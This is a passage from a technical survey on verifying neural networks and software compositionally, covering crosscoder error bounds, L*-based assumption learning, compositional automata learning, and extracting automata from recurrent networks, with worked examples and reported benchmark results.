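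The recipe works through the layers. Let ε_l be the largest possible gap between the real values in layer l and the crosscoder's reconstruction of them. Then

ε_l ≤ K_l ε_(l−1) + e_l,

where K_l is the most that layer l can magnify a difference and e_l is the new error at that layer. If every K_l is 3 and every e_l is 0.1, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.4 after two, 1.3 after three and almost 3,000 after ten. This is the same compounding that Gross and colleagues met in a product of four matrices.

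Part of e_l arises when several features act on the same ReLU unit. For example, ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) is 1, but ReLU(1 − 1) is 0, so a program can't compute each feature's effect separately and add the results. The proof therefore keeps only the strongest feature at each unit and counts the rest as error. In a 33-million-parameter language model that writes stories, the strongest feature accounts for on average 30% of the total at a unit. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raises this to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

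Even so, the paper obtains meaningful bounds only within single layers. The errors are too large to give a non-vacuous guarantee for a complete language model.

### A test for whether a classifier comes apart

These results leave open how common such parts are. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) propose a test for classifiers. They replace a classifier F with several components, one for each class, and choose the class whose component gives the highest score. The test concentrates on inputs near F's decision boundary, where a small change can switch the predicted class. F passes if it has a decomposition that meets three conditions:

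- Among inputs within a distance τ of the boundary, the decomposed classifier predicts a different class from F with probability at most ε.
- For any two components, the units they share make up at most a fraction γ of the units that either one uses.
- Each component leaves out at least a fraction η of F's units.

The first condition alone would accept several copies of F, and the others alone would accept components that give wrong answers. In the experiments, ε is 0.1, γ is 0.5 and η is 0.3. Lee and colleagues can't measure the distance to the boundary directly, so they use the 20% of test inputs on which F's two highest scores are closest. To build each component, a program keeps F's weights fixed and learns which units to switch off. The target is to switch off half of them.

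Only one of the four combinations of network and task passed. BERT-small, a language transformer, passed when sorting texts into 14 classes. The decomposed version disagreed with the original network on 5.2% of the selected inputs, and the largest overlap between components was 0.36. The same kind of network failed when sorting news items into four classes, with 21% disagreement. ResNet-34, a convolutional network, and DeiT-small, a vision transformer, both failed on small images. The abstract's claim that language transformers "largely preserve semantic boundaries under decomposition" is based on only one success in two tasks.

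A suitable decomposition may exist even when this search fails to find one. The test also divides a network only by class, so it doesn't cover divisions like the one between attention scores and copied values.

The successful case is weaker evidence that the components have separate functions than it may seem. If two components each kept a random half of the units, they would share about a quarter of all units and use about three quarters between them. Their overlap, the shared units divided by the units either one uses, would be about one third, which is close to the measured 0.36. The result shows that different halves of BERT-small are each largely sufficient for recognizing one class, but not that training gave each class its own units.

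### From matching classes to a proof

A classifier that passes may still disagree with its decomposition on some inputs near the boundary, and the definition doesn't limit disagreement elsewhere. The disagreement is also estimated from a sample. So even if a solver proved that the decomposed classifier chooses class A for every input in a set X, the original might choose another class for some input in X.

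If the two functions gave the same class for every input in X, that proof would transfer, but their scores could still differ. For example, the scores (3, 1) and (0.2, 0.1) give the same class, but only the first pair has a winning score of at least 2. The exact rewritings in earlier sections preserve every such property because they leave the function unchanged.

Wu and colleagues' comparison with an idealised network suggests what a proof would need. Suppose that, for every input in X, each class's score differs by at most d between the original classifier and the decomposed one. If a solver proves that class A leads every other class by more than 2d in the decomposed classifier throughout X, the original must also choose A for every input in X.

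Both steps are difficult. To prove the lead, a solver has to compare two components on the same input, because computing separate ranges for their scores would lose the connection between them. To prove the limit d, it has to reason about the original network, which the decomposition was meant to avoid. Wu and colleagues had a bound for this step that was quick to compute, but only for networks with one hidden layer and a finite set of inputs. Lee and colleagues leave the link between their test and verification to future work.

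## Learning automata to divide the verification of software

In most of the cases so far, a person supplied the parts, the assumptions or both. For software made of communicating components, a program can work out the assumption instead. Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu introduced this method in 2003, using L*, a learning algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987.

### How L* fills its table

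L* stores the results of its membership queries in a table. Each row belongs to a prefix and each column to a suffix, and the cell shows whether the system accepts the prefix followed by the suffix. If two prefixes have different rows, they must lead to different states, because adding the same suffix to both can produce one word that the system accepts and one that it rejects. If their rows match, L* treats them as leading to the same state until it finds evidence against this.

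The upper part of the table holds one prefix for each state found so far. The lower part holds each of these prefixes with one more symbol added, which shows where the automaton goes next. The table is closed if every lower row matches some upper row, so that every step leads to a known state.

Suppose the system accepts a sequence of a's and b's if the number of a's is a multiple of three. The system accepts the empty sequence, ε, because it has no a's.

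1. L* starts with ε as its only upper prefix and its only suffix. The system accepts ε and b but rejects a. The row for a matches no upper row, so the table is not closed.
2. L* moves a to the upper part and asks about aa and ab. The system rejects both, so their rows match the row for a, and the table is closed.
3. L* builds a hypothesis with two states. A b leaves the first state unchanged and an a leads to the second, which has no way out. This automaton accepts exactly the sequences without an a.
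4. An equivalence query returns the counterexample aaa, which the system accepts and the hypothesis rejects.
5. L* looks for the point where the hypothesis goes wrong. The hypothesis treats the beginning aa like the single a. Replacing aa with a in the counterexample leaves aa, which the system rejects. So the two beginnings are not equivalent, and the remaining suffix, a, tells them apart. L* adds it as a column.
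6. The row for aa now differs from both upper rows, so L* moves aa up and asks about its extensions. The table is closed again, and a second equivalence query confirms the new hypothesis.

| Prefix | Followed by ε | Followed by a |
|---|---|---|
| ε | accept | reject |
| a | reject | reject |
| aa | reject | accept |
| *b* | accept | reject |
| *ab* | reject | reject |
| *aaa* | accept | reject |
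| *aab* | reject | accept |

The italic rows are the lower part of the table. The row for aaa equals the row for ε, so a third a leads back to the start. Filling in the whole table requires answers about eleven different sequences.

Angluin's original version, which Leucker describes in the survey *Learning meets Verification*, instead adds every prefix of a counterexample to the upper part of the table, where some rows may then be the same. The table must therefore also be consistent, which means that if two upper prefixes have the same row, they must still have the same row after any one symbol is added to both. In the example, a and aa have the same row at first, but aa and aaa do not, and fixing this adds the same column as before. The version in the numbered steps is a later improvement by Rivest and Schapire that keeps all upper rows different, so it needs no consistency check.

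The states that L* finds are residual classes. Two sequences are in the same residual class if every continuation gets the same answer after both, so the system must compute the same function of the remaining input after either one. The example has three classes, one for each remainder when the number of a's is divided by three. A finite automaton can represent a system exactly when the system has finitely many residual classes, and the smallest such automaton has one state for each class.

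If the smallest automaton has n states, L* makes at most n − 1 wrong hypotheses, because each is larger than the one before and none can have more than n states. For k symbols and a longest counterexample of length m, the improved version needs on the order of kn² + n log m membership queries, while Angluin's version needs up to the order of kn²m. Being able to ask queries makes a big difference, because finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed set of examples is NP-complete, as Leucker notes. But the bound depends on the number of states, which can be exponential in the number of components in a system.

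### Learning an assumption

*Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) brings together five years of work on learned assumptions. Its components are finite automata whose symbols are actions, such as sending a message. When two components M₁ and M₂ run in parallel, written M₁ ∥ M₂, they perform shared actions together and all other actions independently. A model checker, a program that explores every reachable combination of states, can check whether M₁ ∥ M₂ ever violates a property P, but the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of components.

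The rule for avoiding this resembles CoVeNN's:

if ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩.

Here "true" means that nothing is assumed, and A is an automaton over the actions at the interface. A must allow everything that M₂ can do there and forbid everything that would make M₁ violate P. An assumption at a cut between layers must meet the same two conditions, but it describes a set of numbers instead of a set of action sequences.

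L* aims for the looser limit, the weakest assumption, which the aircraft taxiing study computed directly. No one has to know this automaton in advance, because the model checker can stand in for it:

- **Membership query.** The model checker runs M₁ together with the one sequence in question. If P can't fail, the sequence belongs to the weakest assumption.
- **Equivalence query, part one.** The model checker tests whether M₁ satisfies P under the current hypothesis A. If not, it returns a sequence that A should have forbidden.
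- **Equivalence query, part two.** If M₁ passes, the model checker tests whether M₂ always obeys A. If it does, the proof is complete. If it doesn't, the model checker runs the offending sequence with M₁. If P fails, the whole system has a real error. If P holds, A was too strict, and L* gets the sequence as a counterexample.

Every counterexample that L* receives is a real difference between A and the weakest assumption, so L* would eventually reach the weakest assumption. M₁ passes under that assumption, and the test of M₂ then either completes the proof or finds a real error, so the loop always ends. It often ends before L* reaches the weakest assumption, since any A between the two limits is enough.

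The smallest usable automaton may be smaller than any that L* constructs. Leucker explains that M₂ never performs many of the sequences, so A may either allow or forbid them. L* requires a definite answer for each sequence, so the method answers according to the weakest assumption. A learner that accepted "don't know" might find a smaller assumption, but it would have to solve the NP-complete problem of fitting the smallest automaton to incomplete data.

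### A channel with two components

Păsăreanu and colleagues use the example of a channel in which the component Input repeats the actions input, send, ack, and the component Output repeats send, output, ack. The property requires input and output to alternate, starting with input. They take Input as M₁, so A may refer to send, output and ack.

The first hypothesis allows any sequence of send and ack but no output. Under this assumption, Input could perform "input, send, ack, input", which has two inputs with no output between them. L* therefore receives "send, ack" as a sequence to forbid.

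The second hypothesis has two working states. In the starting state, output is forbidden, ack changes nothing and send leads to the other state. In that state, ack is forbidden, and both output and send lead back to the start. Input satisfies the property under this assumption, and Output satisfies the assumption, so the proof is complete.

The automaton is an odd description of Output, because two sends in a row return it to a state that forbids output. This does no harm, since Output never accepts two sends in a row. Păsăreanu and colleagues change Output to accept them. The model checker then finds that M₂ can perform send, send, output, which A forbids. Input never sends twice without an acknowledgement, so the property still holds, and L* loosens the assumption. It reaches the weakest assumption two hypotheses later, and the proof succeeds.

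### Choosing the actions

A learned assumption can also be larger than necessary because its alphabet includes irrelevant actions. In another example, a server grants two clients a shared resource, and the property is that they never hold it at the same time. Each client can request the resource, be granted it, be denied it or cancel, so the interface has eight actions. L* learns an assumption with eight states, but three are enough if the alphabet contains only the grants and cancellations.

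Păsăreanu and colleagues automate this choice. Their tool starts with the interface actions that appear in the property and adds others when it needs them. A smaller alphabet can't produce a false proof, but it can produce a false alarm. Suppose the alphabet leaves out client 2's cancellations. The system can perform

request 2, grant 2, cancel 2, request 1, grant 1,

which is harmless. With the reduced alphabet, only "grant 2, grant 1" remains, and both clients might be holding the resource. The tool repeats the check with the full alphabet and finds no error. It then compares the real sequence with the false alarm, sees that they differ in cancel 2, adds that action and learns again. In the worst case it ends up with the whole interface, but it never has to invent an action.

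### What learning cost

The experiments cover several sizes of three systems: a model of a self-service petrol station, a graphical user interface called Chiron, and MER, a model of the software that shares resources on the Mars Exploration Rovers. In the main comparison, the tool splits off one module at a time. It learns an assumption for the first module, which becomes the property that the remaining modules must satisfy.

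With alphabet refinement, 13 of the 16 runs finished within the limits of 30 minutes and 1 GB of memory, but only one did without it. The table compares results for some of the larger cases with those from checking the whole system at once.

| System | Assumption, states | Memory, learned | Memory, whole | Time, learned | Time, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol station, 5 customers | 25 | 5.3 MB | 6.3 MB | 47 s | 0.8 s |
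| Chiron, 5 artists, property 1 | 4 | 7.8 MB | 13.4 MB | 6.6 s | 1.2 s |
| Chiron, 5 artists, property 2 | 76 at the limit | unfinished | 15.7 MB | over the limit | 1.5 s |
| MER, 4 users | 10 | 9.6 MB | 14.3 MB | 14 s | 1.5 s |
| MER, 6 users | 14 | 47 MB | over 1 GB | 92 s | unfinished |

Only the last row shows a proof that the model checker could not complete on the whole system. In the 15 cases where the model checker could handle the whole system, learning was always slower, though it used less memory in several of the larger ones.

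The way the modules are divided can affect the memory and time needed for verification more than the size of the assumption does. Păsăreanu and colleagues also tried splitting each system into just two groups. For MER with four users, they put two users in one group and the other two in a second group with the arbiter. The assumption again had ten states, but the checks needed 514 MB instead of 9.6 MB, and 20 minutes instead of 14 seconds. For Chiron's second property, the split into two groups worked better. It needed an assumption of only three states and finished in 18 seconds with five artists, while splitting off one module at a time never finished with more than two artists.

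Even so, the two-group splits rarely saved memory. In 13 of the 14 cases that appear in both sets of experiments, the two-group split used more memory than checking the whole system, even with alphabet refinement.

Other proof rules help in some cases. One gives every component its own assumption A_i, under which that component alone guarantees P. A final check confirms that every violation of P satisfies at least one of the assumptions. With this rule, the tool treated every module separately and proved Chiron's second property for five artists in 58 seconds, but checking the whole system took only 1.5 seconds.

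### The 2008 evaluation

A few well-chosen splits can't show whether the method generally works, so Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, considered every way of dividing each system they studied into two groups of modules. They learned the assumptions automatically and compared the result with checking the whole system. They used two verification tools, FLAVERS and LTSA, and enlarged the systems by adding more repeated tasks, such as customers or users.

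The version of Chiron with two artists has eight modules. Each can go on either side, and the rule treats the sides differently, so there are 254 splits with at least one module on each side. With five artists there are 2,046. Trying them all is feasible in a study of small systems but impractical for an engineer who wants one proof.

The results were mostly negative, and Cobleigh and colleagues call them discouraging. Assume-guarantee reasoning could verify a property in only a few cases on a larger system than the model checker could handle whole, and even then the system was only a few sizes larger. The study considered all two-way splits, so a poor choice of groups is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

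Cobleigh had helped to invent the method he was evaluating. His doctoral thesis, *Automating and evaluating assume-guarantee reasoning* (2007), presents both an algorithm for learning assumptions and the same negative finding.

Păsăreanu and colleagues, including Cobleigh, sound more positive about an earlier study of splits by Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2006). That study covered four properties of the petrol station and nine of Chiron. Păsăreanu and colleagues write that, for most of these properties, learning performed better than checking the whole system and produced assumptions with one state. They selected some of the harder properties for their own experiments, so their table probably understates how well learning does on typical properties of these two systems.

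The two accounts are compatible, because using less memory on a given system doesn't necessarily make a larger one feasible. Checking the whole MER model took about 1 MB for two users, 4 MB for three and 14 MB for four. At that rate, halving the memory needed would not be enough to add another user. To reach much larger systems, a split has to slow the growth in memory, as splitting off one module at a time seems to do for MER.

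The evaluation covers only splits into two groups of whole modules. A system may be easier to divide along lines that cut through its modules.

### Dividing a protocol by phase

*Decomposition for Compositional Verification* (Metzler, Wehrheim and Wonisch, 2008) tests such a division on the two-phase commit protocol, which keeps several copies of a database consistent. A coordinator asks every site to commit a transaction, and each site votes yes or no. The coordinator then tells the sites to complete the transaction if all of them voted yes, and to undo it otherwise. The property to verify is that a single no vote makes every site undo the transaction.

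The obvious split, with the coordinator on one side and all the sites on the other, makes the problem harder. With four sites, the whole protocol has 623,376 states, but the sites alone have nearly 19 million because, without the coordinator, they can behave in ways that never occur in the real system.

Metzler and colleagues divide the protocol by phase instead. They draw a graph with a node for each operation and an arrow from one operation to another if the second follows the first or uses a value that the first sets. A valid cut is a set of operations such that:

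- every operation is in the cut, leads to it or can be reached from it;
- no arrow bypasses the cut;
- an operation that occurs several times is in the cut either every time or not at all.

They also require that nothing outside the cut both leads to it and follows from it, so that the system has a clear before and after. The operations in the cut become the interface. Cutting only at the coordinator's decision isn't valid, because each site also goes directly from voting to being informed, which bypasses the cut. Adding the vote to the cut fixes this.

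Metzler and colleagues then divide the coordinator and each site into two parts. One part contains everything up to the vote and the decision, and the other contains the rest. The decision is the only stored value that has to cross the interface, since nothing later uses the individual votes. They prove that the two parts together can perform exactly the same sequences as the original, and then use L* to learn an assumption.

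| Sites | Whole protocol | Learned, coordinator and sites | Learned, before and after the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | under 1 s | 35 s | 2 s |
| 4 | 6 s | 656 s | 5 s |
| 5 | 227 s | out of memory | 19 s |
| 6 | out of memory | not run | 236 s |
| 7 | not run | not run | out of memory |

Dividing the protocol by phase makes checking twelve times as fast with five sites, and can handle one more site than checking the whole protocol. Each added site multiplies the number of states in the larger part by about 14.5, compared with about 24 for the whole protocol. But the growth is still exponential, so the gain is about as modest as those in the 2008 evaluation.

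Two other valid cuts, at the vote alone and at the message that informs the sites, took 302 and 275 seconds with six sites. The difference between these cuts is small compared with the difference between dividing by phase and dividing by component. The results cover only one property of one protocol, which has a natural halfway point. The program builds the graph and the parts, but a person chose each cut, guided by the advice to keep it small and near the middle.

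Other researchers have automated the choice of how to divide a system. Metzler and colleagues cite work by Nam and Alur that groups a system's variables so that few connections cross between groups. Zhu, He and colleagues, in *Data Mining Based Decomposition for Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, use data mining to choose the division. Bobaru, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou, in *Automated Assume-Guarantee Reasoning by Abstraction Refinement*, keep the division but replace L*. They start with a simplified version of one component and add detail until it works as an assumption. This assumption can be nondeterministic, meaning that one action may lead to several possible states, so it can be much smaller than the one L* produces.

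### Learning the components themselves

All these methods start with a model of the system. Compositional automata learning treats the system as a black box and aims to learn the model as a set of components instead of one large automaton. This avoids the large number of queries L* needs to learn a parallel system as a whole. Suppose ten components run independently, each with three states and two actions. The whole system has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states and 20 actions, so the term kn² in the query bound is about 70 billion. The term is only 18 for each component, which adds up to 180 when the ten are learned separately.

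The difficulty is finding out which actions belong together. Labbaf and colleagues (2023) learn the division for components that never synchronise. Neele and Sammartino (2023) allow components to share actions, but their learner needs the division in advance. *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (Henry, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) removes both restrictions. Its learner receives only the list of actions and works out the groups, which may overlap, while learning the components.

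The groups follow from the fact that a parallel system accepts a sequence exactly when every component accepts its own part of it. A component's part is the sequence with all actions outside that component deleted. If the system rejects a sequence, at least one component must therefore reject its part. If each of these parts also comes from some accepted sequence, no component can reject its part, so the grouping must be wrong.

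For example, suppose a system has three actions. The actions a and b must alternate, starting with a, and c is possible at any time. The learner starts with each action in its own group. It observes that the system accepts the empty sequence and ab, but rejects b. The component for b has to accept b, because this is its part of ab. For the components for a and c, the part of b is the empty sequence, which they also have to accept. So any three components with these alphabets would together accept b, although the system rejects it. Further learning within the components cannot fix this. The learner has to put a and b in one group, so that a single component can accept ab and reject b. Since c does not depend on a or b, it can stay in its own group.

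A counterexample does not always require new groups. If some component can reject the sequence without contradicting earlier observations, the error may be in that component's automaton rather than in the grouping, so the learner corrects only the automaton. If the observations rule out the grouping, the learner changes it and restarts the affected components. Henry and colleagues prove that the process ends with a correct model if the equivalence queries are answered correctly.

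Shared actions complicate the membership queries. In one of the paper's examples, two components share the action b. One could perform b immediately, but the other has to perform a or c first. The whole system therefore rejects b at the start, and this rejection doesn't show which component is responsible. Henry and colleagues extend L* so that such a cell in the observation table can remain unknown until the learner finds a sequence that settles it. The learner may also draw a wrong conclusion about a component from a counterexample, so the algorithm can undo earlier conclusions.

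They tested their tool, COALA, on more than 630 systems from three benchmark sets. Compared with learning the whole system as one automaton, it needed up to 100,000 times fewer membership queries. On most of the systems with parallel components, it also needed fewer equivalence queries, by up to a factor of ten. The largest savings depend on the system having parts that run mostly independently.

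Equivalence queries are also weaker for a black box than in Păsăreanu and colleagues' method, where the model checker has models of both components, so its answer is a proof. COALA has only the running system, so it must replace the equivalence query with tests, as other black-box learning does. Tests can miss a difference between the learned model and the system, so a property proved of the model may not hold for the system.

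COALA also groups actions by which ones constrain each other, regardless of the property to be proved. In the commit protocol, the existing components were a poor way to divide the proof. Recovering a system's components is therefore a different task from finding a good decomposition for verification, although the recovered components could be candidates.

### Finite alphabets and real numbers

Every system in these experiments has finitely many states and actions, and the methods depend on this. L* reaches the weakest assumption only if that assumption has finitely many residual classes. Alphabet refinement ends because the interface has finitely many actions to add. Even a finite alphabet can be too large, since according to Henry and colleagues, current learning algorithms do not scale beyond a few hundred input and output symbols.

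Researchers have extended L* to timed systems, one kind of system with real-valued input. Every action in a timed system carries the time at which it happens, so the alphabet is infinite. Leucker describes learners for event-recording automata, which measure the time since each action last occurred and compare it with fixed constants. The learner groups times that these comparisons can't distinguish and treats each combination of an action and a group as one symbol. If the constants have an upper bound, the number of groups is finite, and L* can learn the resulting language.

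This works because the type of automaton determines in advance which times are interchangeable. If an automaton has only one clock and compares its time only with whole numbers, then 1.2 and 1.7 always have the same effect. With several clocks, the grouping must also depend on which clocks have larger fractional parts, because those clocks reach their next whole number sooner.

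## Extracting an automaton from a recurrent network

A recurrent network that reads text doesn't need anyone to group its inputs, because letters or words already form a finite alphabet. Only its state consists of real numbers. The network starts from a fixed list of numbers h₀ and updates the list after each symbol x_t:

h_t = g(h_{t−1}, x_t).

A second function turns the final state into an answer, such as accept or reject. Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) treat such a network as an automaton with infinitely many states. Extraction is the search for a finite automaton that gives the same answers.

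There is some reason to expect that an automaton can be extracted from a recurrent network. *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2022) cites experiments from 1989 in which a small recurrent network learned a language that a finite automaton can recognise. The network's states formed clusters that resembled the automaton's states.

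A network with a single state value shows both the idea and its weakness. It reads zeros and ones, starts at h₀ = 0, and computes

h_t = |0.995h_{t−1} − x_t|,

which takes two ReLU units. It accepts if the final value is below 0.5. Suppose its task is to accept sequences with an even number of ones. If the weight were 1 instead of 0.995, the state would be exactly 0 after an even number of ones and exactly 1 after an odd number. With 0.995 it drifts slightly.

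### Using the network as the teacher

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) applies L* to a trained network. A program can answer a membership query by running the network on the sequence. Equivalence queries are harder, because the program can't list the network's states and compare them with the automaton's.

Earlier methods divided the network's state space into cells before the extraction began and treated each cell as one automaton state. A method that Omlin and Giles published in 1996 cuts the range of every state value into equal intervals. With only two intervals per value, 50 values give 2⁵⁰ cells, about 10¹⁵. Other methods group sampled states into a chosen number of clusters, but a poor choice can merge states that the network treats differently.

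Weiss and colleagues start with a single cell and divide it only when they have evidence that it is too coarse. From the current cells, their program builds an automaton whose transitions and answers come from the first network state found in each cell. It then follows this automaton and L*'s hypothesis in parallel, starting with the shortest sequences, and looks for two kinds of conflict:

- The network and the hypothesis give different answers to a sequence. This sequence is a counterexample, and L* uses it to correct the hypothesis.
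- Two sequences lead to the same cell but to different states of the hypothesis. L* never proposes redundant states, so there must be an ending that makes the hypothesis accept one sequence and reject the other. The program adds this ending to both and runs them on the network. If the network disagrees with the hypothesis on either one, L* gets a counterexample. Otherwise the network also tells the two sequences apart, so the program splits the cell.

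In the example, L* queries a few short sequences and proposes the two-state automaton with the states "even" and "odd". The empty sequence and the sequence 1 both fall into the only cell, but they lead to different states of the hypothesis. The network accepts the first and rejects the second, as the hypothesis predicts, so the error is in the cell. The program splits the cell at 0.5, halfway between the two values of h. The cells now match the hypothesis, so the program accepts the hypothesis.

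A search that starts with one cell can stop too early, so in a larger network the first split cuts along the ten state values that differ most. This can create up to 1,024 cells, while each later split adds only one.

### Small automata and hidden mistakes

Weiss and colleagues first tested the method on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages over zeros and ones. They trained one network with 100 values per layer on each language, and the method recovered the correct automaton from each network in under two seconds.

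They then generated 54 random automata with five or ten states and trained a network on each one's language. With a limit of 30 seconds per network, the method recovered the original automaton exactly in 36 cases. Nine of the networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), a common type, trained on the languages of ten-state automata. Eight of these yielded automata with ten or eleven states, and the other yielded one with 155. On average, these automata agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of random sequences, even at a length of 1,000 symbols.

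A harder language consists of letters and correctly nested parentheses. No finite automaton can recognise it at unlimited depth, because each depth is a separate residual class. After three open parentheses, for example, the remaining input must close three. L* therefore learned one more level with each counterexample. It reached depth 8 within 400 seconds, and the resulting automata agreed with the networks on 99.98% of their training sequences. When the program searched for counterexamples by random sampling instead, it reached only depth 2 for one network and depth 3 for the other.

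Both networks had correctly classified all of the roughly 44,600 training sequences, but within seconds the search found a sequence with unbalanced parentheses that one of the networks accepted.

Another network learned to recognise simple email addresses. It made no mistakes on 40,000 training and 2,000 test sequences. In under two seconds, the method found that the network accepts "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the one supplied at the start. But the method never obtained a useful automaton for this network. After about three minutes, L* produced one with 134 states that classified the training set hardly better than chance, and the extraction then ran out of time.

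The method is good at finding mistakes even when it fails to find a good automaton, because each counterexample is a sequence that the program has actually run on the network and so doesn't depend on the cells being right. Every state of the learned automaton also reflects a difference in how the network treats real sequences, though the automaton may have too few states.

### Why a matching automaton is not a proof

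The method accepts an automaton after comparing it with a finite summary of the network, not with the network itself. Weiss and colleagues state that agreement with the summary does not guarantee equivalence to the network. In one of the 54 experiments, the method accepted a two-state automaton for a network that had learned a language requiring five states. The reported averages imply that this automaton agreed with the network on only about 80% of random sequences.

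The example with zeros and ones fails less visibly. The network gives the right answer for every sequence of up to 139 symbols. But if it reads a 1 followed by 139 zeros, its state shrinks to 0.995¹³⁹, or about 0.498. This is below 0.5, so the network wrongly accepts the sequence. The method accepts the even-odd automaton anyway, because it follows only one network state from each cell. It checks that a 0 takes the state 1 to 0.995, which is still in the "odd" cell, but it never checks a state near 0.5.

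A proof would have to cover every state in a cell. For example, the cells could be [0, 0.4] for "even" and [0.6, 1] for "odd". If the weight were exactly 1, each symbol would take every state in a cell into the cell that the automaton predicts. A solver could prove this with four queries, one for each pair of cell and symbol, each involving one step of the network. The cells would then form an inductive invariant, so the automaton would be correct for sequences of any length. With the weight 0.995, the proof correctly fails, because a 0 takes the state 0.6 to 0.597, which lies outside both cells.

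### No exact equivalence test for every network

No program can answer equivalence queries exactly for all recurrent networks. Bollig presents a proof that it is undecidable whether a recurrent network accepts any sequence at all, even if its state update uses only ReLU units. An exact equivalence test would decide this by comparing the network with an automaton that rejects every sequence.

The proof turns a probabilistic automaton, which chooses each next state at random, into a network. The network's state lists the probability of being in each state of the automaton, and reading a symbol multiplies this list by that symbol's table of transition probabilities. The network has only one weight matrix for its state, so the construction copies the automaton's states, with only one symbol leading into each copy. For copies that belong to symbols other than the one being read, the network computes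 ReLU(p − 1), which is 0 because p is at most 1. The network can then do the same calculation as the automaton. Earlier researchers had proved that no program can decide whether a probabilistic automaton accepts some sequence with at least a given probability.

The result depends on allowing sequences of any length. For a fixed length, a program can copy the state update once per symbol and obtain an ordinary ReLU network. The example needs 280 units for 140 symbols. Two more units per symbol can force each input x to be 0 or 1, because

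ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) = 0.5

holds only for those two values. A complete solver would eventually find the mistake in this network, though the time it needs may grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. And a proof for 140 symbols doesn't cover 141.

### Checking the property during learning

Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2021) take a different approach in *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks*. Bollig and Leucker are among the co-authors. The aim is to check one property, and the learned automaton is only a means to that end. The property is itself a finite automaton that describes which sequences the network may accept. The method works as follows:

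1. L* asks the network membership queries and proposes an automaton.
2. A model checker tests whether this automaton satisfies the property.
3. If it doesn't, the model checker returns a sequence that the automaton wrongly accepts, and the program runs this sequence on the network. If the network also accepts it, the program reports a violation. If not, L* gets the sequence as a counterexample.
4. If the automaton satisfies the property, the program compares it with the network on random sequences. L* gets any sequence that reveals an error in the automaton, and the process continues. If the program finds none, it reports that the property holds.

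Only one of the two answers, a reported violation, is certain here, whereas both are certain in the loop for learning assumptions about software. A reported violation is a real sequence that anyone can rerun on the network. An error in the learned automaton can't produce a false violation, because the procedure checks each candidate on the network before reporting it.

A result that the property holds is statistical. If the automaton and the network disagree on more than a fraction ε of the sequences the program might draw, the chance that n independent draws all miss the disagreement is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1%, about 4,600 draws bring this chance below 1%. The method repeats the test for each new hypothesis, so it needs more draws to keep the overall risk below 1%.

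Even then, the network may violate the property on one sequence in ten thousand, and the guarantee applies only to the distribution from which the program draws. In the example, the property could be that the network rejects every sequence with exactly one 1, which the even-odd automaton satisfies. If the program draws only sequences of up to 139 symbols, it can never find a disagreement, however many it draws. If it drew random sequences of 1,000 symbols, it would find a disagreement almost at once, because the network would be wrong on over 40% of them.

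Checking the property first can reveal a violation before a complete automaton has been extracted. Even a crude hypothesis is often enough to suggest a violation, which the program can test straight away. For a network like the email classifier, whose behaviour no small automaton describes, a violation found this way may be the only useful result.

### Turning the network into code

Another option is to replace the network with the machine extracted from it. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, present MIPS, which turns a small recurrent network into a Python program. It has four stages:

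1. An automatic search looks for the smallest network that solves the task without errors on test data.
2. MIPS simplifies the weights without changing what the network computes, apart from a final step that rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It groups the network's states and tries to read them as bits or whole numbers. This gives a table with the next state and output for each state and input.
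4. It searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table and writes them as code.

In a network that adds two binary numbers, for example, the states form four clusters. MIPS represents them as two bits, the output digit and the carry. In other tasks the states lie on a regular grid. If a state value is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can treat the values as the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5.

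MIPS reads clusters as bits by trying every way of assigning bit patterns to them, so the computation needed grows quickly with the number of bits. There are 24 possible assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 2 × 10¹³ for four.

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 algorithmic tasks, and it solved 32. GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, solved 30 when asked to write a program. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 did not, so together they solved 43. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4, so we can infer little from these results about how MIPS would compare with current models. Unlike GPT-4, however, MIPS learns only from examples of the task and doesn't rely on human-written code.

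An engineer can verify the resulting program with ordinary software tools, but the proof applies to the program, not the network. In the earlier example, MIPS's rounding step would change the weight 0.995 to 1, so the program would be right on sequences where the network is wrong. This is an improvement if the program replaces the network, but if the network stays in use, it will still make errors on long sequences, and the proof won't reveal them.

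### Reading real numbers digit by digit

*Verifying And Interpreting Neural Networks using Finite Automata* (Sälzer, Alsmann and colleagues, 2022) translates a ReLU network that isn't recurrent into a finite automaton that represents its function exactly. The automaton reads real numbers in binary, one digit at a time, so its alphabet is finite. Each symbol is a column containing the next digit of every input and output. The automaton accepts if the outputs are those the network computes from the inputs.

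A real number can have infinitely many digits, so the automaton has to read infinite sequences. A Büchi automaton accepts such a sequence if it can pass through accepting states infinitely often while reading it. Sälzer and colleagues need only a simple kind, in which a run that reaches an accepting state stays in accepting states from then on. This restriction makes several standard operations easier.

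The construction combines small automata for multiplying by a constant, adding, and applying ReLU. The ReLU automaton has a fixed size and checks that the output equals the input if the input's sign is plus, and is zero if the sign is minus. The addition automaton mainly has to store the carry. To connect them, the construction adds tracks for intermediate values, runs the small automata side by side, and then removes the extra tracks.

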